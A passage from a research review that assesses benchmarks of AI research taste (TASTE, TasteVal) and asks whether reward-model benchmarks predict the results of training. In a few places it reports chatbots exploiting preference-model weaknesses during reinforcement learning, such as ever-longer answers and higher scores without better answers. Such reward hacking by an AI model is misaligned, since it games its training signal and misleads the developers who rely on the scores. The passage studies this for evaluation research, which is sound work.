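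To look for other biases, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which more tractable and which more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their answers on importance (0.56 to 0.83), but those answers hardly predicted the experts' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their answers on novelty predicted the experts' choices much better (0.36 to 0.51), but were almost unrelated to the models' overall preferences. So the models could detect something the experts valued, but gave it almost no weight. A judge that always chose the proposal it rated more novel would probably have scored higher on TASTE, though this shortcut could fail badly on proposals that are new but pointless.

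### Objections to the labels

One researcher, R1, supplied 38 of the 92 gold labels (41%). Before the cap, R1 had supplied 110 of 166. Two others together supplied 41, and four of the ten researchers supplied none because they never expressed strong confidence on proposals that were far enough apart. When R1 was strongly confident about two proposals for the same question, the other discussion pair agreed 62% of the time, compared with 68% for all researchers together, although R1's figure comes from only 30 comparisons. TASTE therefore measures agreement with three people more than agreement with the field. However, outside researchers check the labels, which limits how idiosyncratic they can be, and LMCA, the dataset of rated arguments, depends even more on one rater.

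The 77% figure for human agreement is partly simulated. Often no researcher in the opposing pairs had scored both proposals, so the team combined scores from two researchers who had each read one of them. If R1 gave a proposal on prompt injection a 4 and one on deceptive models a 2, but a strict researcher gave the first a 2 and a generous one gave the second a 3, this counts as a disagreement, even if both would have ranked the proposals as R1 did. Baig and colleagues also report the usual measure, in which the same outside researcher scored both proposals. That gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. The simulation probably understates human agreement slightly.

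The team also collected scores from four of the researchers for another 24 questions, which started from published papers, but left these out because agreement was much lower. The lower agreement may well reflect poorer data, as the team believes. But if researchers find some kinds of proposal harder to agree on, leaving those out makes the task look easier for people than it is.

Readers of the announcement asked whether the comparison between people and models was fair, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. Before discussion, strongly confident researchers agreed on pairs from different questions 54% of the time, or 59% if the scores were at least two points apart, which is close to Fable 5's overall score. One of the researchers replied that reasoning models should be able to use a larger thinking budget better than a staged discussion,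 but accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The reader who thought the people had too little time also pointed out that the models could not search the web. Searching would be most useful for checking whether someone had already done the proposed work, which the rubric told judges to penalise.

Another problem is that models helped to filter the AI-written proposals. Opus 4.6 chose the best of every four, and model judges helped to choose among the remaining proposals and among ten versions of each. This filtering removes the differences in quality that models can detect and leaves the ones they miss. Opus 4.6 scored 45% on the final pairs, and models that miss the same differences would also score low. On unfiltered proposals, some of which are plainly bad, the same models might agree with experts more often.

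It is less clear that human-written proposals would have given different results. In a separate exercise, researchers compared the AI's proposals with paraphrased human ones and preferred each kind about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the exercise mainly shows that quick comparisons are unreliable. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues had secretly entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship. Nobody noticed, and one came last and the other 37th out of 74.

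### Labels from measured results

A benchmark can avoid these problems by running the experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model chooses experiments for a given problem and scores the model by what the experiments achieve.

TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data, training small language models and modelling human preferences. The details are secret so that no model can train on them. The model under test reads the task and describes an experiment in words to a second model, always Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs it and reports back. The model under test then designs the next experiment. It never writes code, so its programming skill has little effect. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used in AI research.

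Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same rules with the same coding model and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert reaches a given score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If their final scores differ, their times are compared at the lower score. Very recent models are first compared with Opus 5, and the result is then converted into a multiple of the human baseline.

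The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert, including salary. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, ignoring how long they took, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of that growth speeding up. The recent improvement is therefore mostly in how quickly models reach good results.

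The models did not win by having original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Most of the more successful submissions combined existing methods. The best human runs were more careful about chance. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

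The tasks suit AI systems because scoring usually takes under ten minutes and gives a clear number, and all the experiments fit on one chip. The human baseline is the best of about three attempts per task, so stronger experts might have done better. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out an important part of research taste, deciding which problems are worth solving.

### Predicting the outcome of an experiment

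Someone who can predict how an experiment will turn out can skip the ones that would fail. Baig and colleagues cite *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Wen, Si and colleagues, which took its labels from experimental results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this kind of prediction on 1,173 experiments from their own records. A model reads the task, the description of an experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same attempt with their scores, then predicts the new score.

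They measure the error relative to how much scores had been changing:

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier consecutive scores

If scores have been changing by 0.02 from one experiment to the next, and a model predicts 0.81 for an experiment that scores 0.80, its scaled error is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. Scaled errors above 2 count as 2, so a few large errors don't dominate the average.

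Always predicting that the last score will repeat gives an average error of 0.61, and always predicting the best score so far gives 0.56. Even a perfect forecaster would be off by at least 0.21, because identical experiments give slightly different results. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this minimum by running 24 experiments nine more times each. The newest models have an error of about 0.41, which closes about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. Progress has been slow, at around 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

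This test has no noise from expert disagreement and covers far more cases than TASTE's 92 pairs, but it is narrower. A model that knows the scores of ten similar experiments can extrapolate from them, whereas a judge of research proposals has no earlier results from the same project, and nobody can later tell from a single number which proposal was better.

### Trailing in agreement, leading in results

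Both TasteVal and TASTE tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. On four of TasteVal's tasks, the multiplier rose eightfold, from 0.14 for Opus 4.5 to 1.12 for Opus 5, which put Opus 5 level with the experts. On TASTE, however, Opus 4.5 scored 54% and Opus 5 scored 51%. TASTE's margin of error is wide enough to hide a modest improvement, but an eightfold improvement in the same skill would probably have shown.

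Feedback explains much of the difference. A judge in TASTE gives one verdict on each pair and never learns whether it was right, whereas a model in TasteVal can recover from a poor choice within hours. If only one in five of its experiments improves the result, the chance that at least one of ten helps is 89%. A model can therefore make rapid progress with mediocre foresight, as long as it reads the scores correctly and keeps experimenting. Consistent with this explanation, models improved slowly at predicting outcomes while multipliers rose about 85-fold over much the same period.

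In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld feedback on four tasks by hiding the validation data and the scoring method. They told the model only that a score existed. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the scores, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with experts who couldn't.

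The two benchmarks also test different kinds of judgement. TasteVal supplies the problem, while TASTE's researchers had to consider whether a problem was worth four months of someone's time. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner likewise gave the problems and benchmarks to their AI agents, which reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models. The agents' best methods also worked on a held-back benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on.

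The experts' preferences may also be wrong. If researchers systematically undervalue some kind of project, a model that recognises its value will score lower on TASTE but higher on tests that measure projects' results. The same doubt applies to *IdeaTaste*, for which Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but fell well short on the concrete approaches. A model could do badly on this comparison because its ideas were poor or because it proposed good work that nobody did.

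Nothing in the current results shows that models do badly on TASTE because they have better judgement than the experts. If the experts are right more often than not, a model with better judgement should still agree with them more often than chance. Most of the models didn't, and the weight they gave to answering the question looks like an ordinary mistake.

Carrying out TASTE's proposals would help settle the matter, but at the fellowship's computing budget of $15,000 a month, four months of work on each of the 50 proposals would cost $3 million in computing alone. The results would show which projects had worked as planned, but not whether a successful study of prompt injection mattered more than a successful study of deceptive models. The only available judges of that are again experts who disagree.

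## Experiments on whether a benchmark score predicts the result of training

A developer choosing a preference model wants the one that will produce the best chatbot, but even a benchmark with accurate labels may not identify it. To test benchmarks on this, researchers train a chatbot with each of several preference models, or have each model select answers, and check which benchmark's scores predicted the results. Few groups have done this because every preference model needs its own training run and evaluation.

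### Nine chatbots judged by arena visitors

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and tested whether its scores predict the result of training. One part of PPE consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers by 20 chatbots. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, taken from GPQA and four other question sets, each with 32 responses from a single chatbot. The researchers used no expert annotators or model judges because they thought both would introduce bias. They argued that a large number of votes reduces the influence of any one person's taste, and that style doesn't affect the result when a program checks an answer.

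The paper reports that 6,120 people cast the benchmark's votes. However, an appendix gives the same number for the 12,190 votes later cast on the trained chatbots, with an average of 1.99 votes per person, which matches 12,190 divided by 6,120. The figure therefore probably belongs to the later votes, and it is unclear how many people cast the benchmark's votes.

For the training experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open chatbot, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine preference models scored all the answers. For each preference model, the answer it scored highest became the chosen answer for that prompt, and another answer, picked at random, became the rejected one. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama on each preference model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones but doesn't score new answers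 during training. The nine resulting chatbots differed only in which preference model had labelled their data. For six days in September 2024, arena visitors compared them with one another and with unmodified Llama models.

The best of the nine trained models scored 1216 on the arena's scale and the original Llama scored 1178, so visitors would prefer the trained model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly lower than the original, though within the margin of error. Whether training helped therefore depended largely on the choice of preference model.

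Pairwise accuracy on the arena votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the checkable questions predicted them less well, and the published scores imply a correlation of about 0.6. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the results. A preference model's ability to rank the benchmark's 20 chatbots in the right overall order barely predicted the results. The best correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.80 when the researchers judged each preference model mainly by its weakest categories, such as mathematics or hard prompts, rather than its average. They suggest this is because a chatbot can exploit any weakness in the preference model during training.

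With only nine chatbots, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the advantage of votes over answer keys could easily be due to chance. Vote accuracy was also the best of many measures the researchers compared, so its correlation is probably inflated. Two preference models called Athene ranked first and second on both vote accuracy and the result of training, and four of the benchmark's authors helped build them.

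A larger problem is that arena visitors both supplied the benchmark's labels and judged the trained chatbots. Most of the training prompts, 7,000 of the 8,000, also came from the same pool of arena conversations. A preference model that had learned the visitors' taste for a certain style would score well on the benchmark and train chatbots that the visitors liked. When the researchers corrected the chatbots' scores for length and formatting, the correlation with vote accuracy fell slightly, while the correlation with the checkable questions did not change. The experiment is good evidence that arena votes predict what arena visitors will like, but it can't show whether they predict what a physicist would think of a chatbot's physics. Because the experiment included no expert labels, it isn't evidence against using them.

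### RewardBench 2 and the choice of the best answer

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 mainly against outcomes that programs can check. About 70% of the benchmark's 1,865 items are based on unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Many benchmarks instead reuse prompts from the tests that developers later use to evaluate chatbots, which can by itself create a correlation between scores on the two. The researchers compared their prompts with twenty such tests and found no overlap.

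The items cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In most sections, a preference model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Experts contributed little to the labels. For factual accuracy, for example, two language models checked the answers, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items where they disagreed.

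The section with several right answers contains 102 questions, such as one that asks for a colour of the rainbow. A model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. For example, a hypothetical model that scores red 3.0, green 2.6 and brown 1.0 meets both conditions, because green is 1.6 above brown and only 0.4 below red. If it scored green 1.2, the order would still be correct, but the gap would be 0.2 and the spread 1.8. Training a chatbot with those scores would push it more strongly towards saying "red" than away from saying "brown".

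Scores are about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The best model in the published results, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, got 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on following precise instructions.

To test whether the benchmark predicts performance in best-of-N selection, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chatbot at an early stage of its training, write 16 answers to each question in seven test sets. Each of 113 preference models then picked the answer it scored highest for each question. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The factual accuracy section was the best single predictor, and the mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well.

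The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak chatbot. The stronger ones they tried got so many of their 16 answers right that it mattered little which answer a preference model picked. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to cases where selection can make a large difference. The 113 models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested selection on more than 18,000 pairs covering 49 kinds of request. GPT-4 labelled the pairs, and in a sample, people agreed with its labels on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. In one version of the test, a preference model has to rank the best answer above every worse answer on a list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 84% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 71% of the lists.

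Zhou and colleagues then had preference models choose among five answers to questions from other test sets. The benchmark's rankings generally matched how well the models chose. The lists usually predicted this better than the pairs, and RewardBench predicted it poorly. The researchers did not run reinforcement learning because they considered it too slow and unstable, so their results apply only to choosing among answers.

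### When a high score fails to help

Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 preference models to train copies of Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Unlike DPO, PPO scores new answers throughout training. A penalty stops the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behaviour. They measured the result as the average score on nine tests, where the chatbot scored 54.1 before PPO. The selection results in the table come from a different mix of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

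| Preference models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 selection | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the chatbot's own lineage, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three like these, but with deliberately flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the chatbot's lineage, trained on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

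The preference models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among finished answers, but they worked poorly when used for training. The top scorer, at 72.6, left the chatbot at 54.5, close to its starting score. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model but were trained differently afterward, and this difference seems to have been enough to cause the poor results. The researchers repeated these runs with a weaker penalty and found the same gap.

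Among the nine well-matched preference models, the benchmark score had almost no relation to the result of training. The best training result, 60.7, came from a model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. The score was useful for identifying models bad enough to do harm, but not for ranking the decent ones.

Over all 17 models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark score and training result. The correlation is positive only because of the three models with flipped labels. Without them, it is −0.72, because the highest scorers were mostly the mismatched models. PPE's arena votes didn't predict the results for these 14 models either, with a correlation of −0.29.

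Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the recipe of a high-scoring preference model and apply it to their own chatbot, instead of downloading the model. This seems sound, but the evidence on lineage comes from only three preference models and one chatbot. They also report the best version of each chatbot saved during training, so a chatbot that improved and then got worse would still look successful.

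The paper has also appeared as *RewardEval*. The abstract under that title on the ICLR 2026 website is identical except for the benchmark's name, and a later listing of the conference papers gives the title as *RewardBench 2* and names Malik and colleagues.

### Why equally accurate models train differently

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, but reinforcement learning depends on it. Suppose that a chatbot gives a good answer half the time and a bad answer half the time. One preference model scores the answers 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both are 100% accurate. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push towards the good answer at each step is proportional to

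p(1 − p)(r_good − r_bad)

where p is the current probability of the good answer and r_good and r_bad are the scores. This is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for the first model and 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 for the second, so the chatbot initially learns 80 times more slowly from the second. Multiplying the second model's scores by 80 would fix this example. But a real preference model may give widely different scores to one chatbot's answers and nearly identical scores to another's, so no single multiplier would work for both.

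*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measured reward variance, which is how much a preference model's scores vary across a chatbot's answers to the same prompt. In one set of experiments, the variance had a correlation of 0.66 with how much those scores rose in training, but only 0.26 with the rise in true quality, as estimated by a separate preference model. High variance therefore makes a chatbot learn faster, but it may learn to score well without giving better answers.

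Optimisation also exposes mistakes that an ordinary test set rarely contains. In PPE, the preference model InternLM2-7B chose among answers by Claude 3 Haiku to the checkable questions. Its choices were right 56.5% of the time on average with the number of answers at which it did best, but 46.2% of the time with all 32. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the model overrates. Reinforcement learning then makes such wrong answers more frequent.

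In *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and PPE's votes. The researchers used each judge to train a copy of the smaller Qwen3-8B. Both copies received steadily rising scores from their judges. On outside tests, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the other copy's performance collapsed.

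The researchers looked for an explanation in the judges' written reasons. In one of their examples, someone says a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. A judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easier to read. A chatbot trained by this judge would learn to write bullet points. On PPE's votes, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 62% of its correct choices, and Qwen3-14B did so for 37%.

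This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges against them, and a judge's stated reason may not be what determined its choice. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the chatbot it trained, which may have helped for the reasons Malik and colleagues found. Comparing reasons is still attractive for expert benchmarks because experts can explain their preferences. LMCA's raters already score centrality, strength and correctness separately, so a builder could check whether a judge finds the same faults in a critique as the experts.

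*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that preference models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily produce chatbots with better results on ArenaHard. The researchers considered a preference model's vulnerability to exploitation more important than its score. When they trained a chatbot with a 7-billion-parameter preference model, its answers grew longer and longer, but with a 72-billion-parameter model the length stayed much more stable.

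### Benchmarks matched to the task

General benchmarks may predict training results poorly because they test the wrong subject. The best evidence for this comes from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which trained a chatbot with each of 17 preference models and compared the results with the models' scores on two benchmarks. Scores on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10%. The starting chatbot was again an early Tulu model, so a specialised benchmark can predict the results of reinforcement learning at least in some settings.

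*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether preference models can adapt to individual users. Its rankings correlated at 0.37 with results after PPO, compared with 0.03 for a benchmark based on arena data. For best-of-N selection, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.09. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six preference models. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the results don't establish that the personalised benchmark is better, though it may be.

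The closest example from a professional field is *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of long counselling conversations. *PRMB* measured how similar the replies selected by preference models were to those of reference counsellors. This similarity had a correlation of 0.70 with the models' ranking on PRMB and 0.63 with their ranking on RewardBench 2. The difference is far too small to show that the specialised benchmark is the better predictor. Similarity to a counsellor's reply is also a crude measure of quality, since a good reply can be worded differently.

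A matched benchmark can also detect faults that a general score misses. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, 24 of which had published RewardBench scores. Those scores correlated at 0.80 with accuracy on labelled questions about safety and morality. Higher-scoring models also tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more often, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52. The correlation for gender stereotypes was −0.37, which is not statistically significant.

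The leading models had opposite biases that cancelled out, so their overall bias scores looked harmless. One highly ranked Skywork scorer was nearly neutral overall, but when comparing two sentences that continued a text, it scored the gender-stereotyped one higher in about 64% of pairs and the racially stereotyped one lower in about 57%. Of 16 purpose-built preference models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly avoided them. A developer who looked only at RewardBench scores would not see this bias. The wording of the prompt affected some results, and the researchers did not train any chatbots with these models, so it is unknown how much of the bias would carry over.

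### An experiment for expert-rated benchmarks

No experiment seems to have tested whether scores on a benchmark with expert ratings, such as LMCA or TASTE, predict the result of training. Existing results don't answer this question, because their outcomes didn't involve experts judging work that is hard to judge. Arena votes predicted what arena visitors liked, and RewardBench 2 scores predicted selection on questions with checkable answers.

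Writing critiques of short philosophical and political positions would be a suitable task, because experts can judge them fairly quickly. Researchers could build 20 preference models from the same model as the chatbot they plan to train, which would remove the effect of lineage. Five would learn from arena votes, five from pairs with checkable answers, five from expert ratings and five from a mixture. The amount of training data would vary within each group so that some models were better than others. Researchers would then test all 20 on PPE, RewardBench 2 and LMCA's test of ordering critiques of the same position, with no position appearing in both the training and the test data.

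Each preference model would be used to train a separate copy of the chatbot by reinforcement learning, with the same prompts and penalty. Each would also select the best of 16 critiques by the untrained chatbot, because a model that selects well can still be bad for training. Training one more copy on random scores would show how much the process changes the chatbot when the scores carry no information.

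The main outcome would be how often experts preferred a trained chatbot's critique to the untrained chatbot's, without knowing which was which. The experts should not have rated LMCA or worked closely with the people who did. Otherwise the experiment would share PPE's weakness, because the same taste would shape both the labels and the outcome. The experts should also judge versions of the chatbot saved at several points in training, because it may improve at first and then learn to exploit the preference model.

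With 200 comparisons per chatbot, the standard error of each win rate would be about 3.5 percentage points. Twenty chatbots would need 4,000 comparisons, or roughly 670 hours of expert time at ten minutes each, and judging the selected critiques and earlier versions would take more time. Twenty chatbots would probably be enough to detect a true correlation of 0.7 between a benchmark's scores and the outcome. To distinguish a benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 from one with a correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 55 preference models per benchmark if each benchmark scored a separate set, and somewhat fewer if both scored the same models.

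Independent experts could still share the mistakes of the experts who labelled the benchmark. A smaller version of the experiment could check for this by training chatbots to propose machine-learning experiments and then running the proposals, as TasteVal does. A benchmark might predict which proposals experts prefer but not which ones work. Developers could then use it to estimate expert approval, but would have little reason to train a research system with the preference models that score highest on it.
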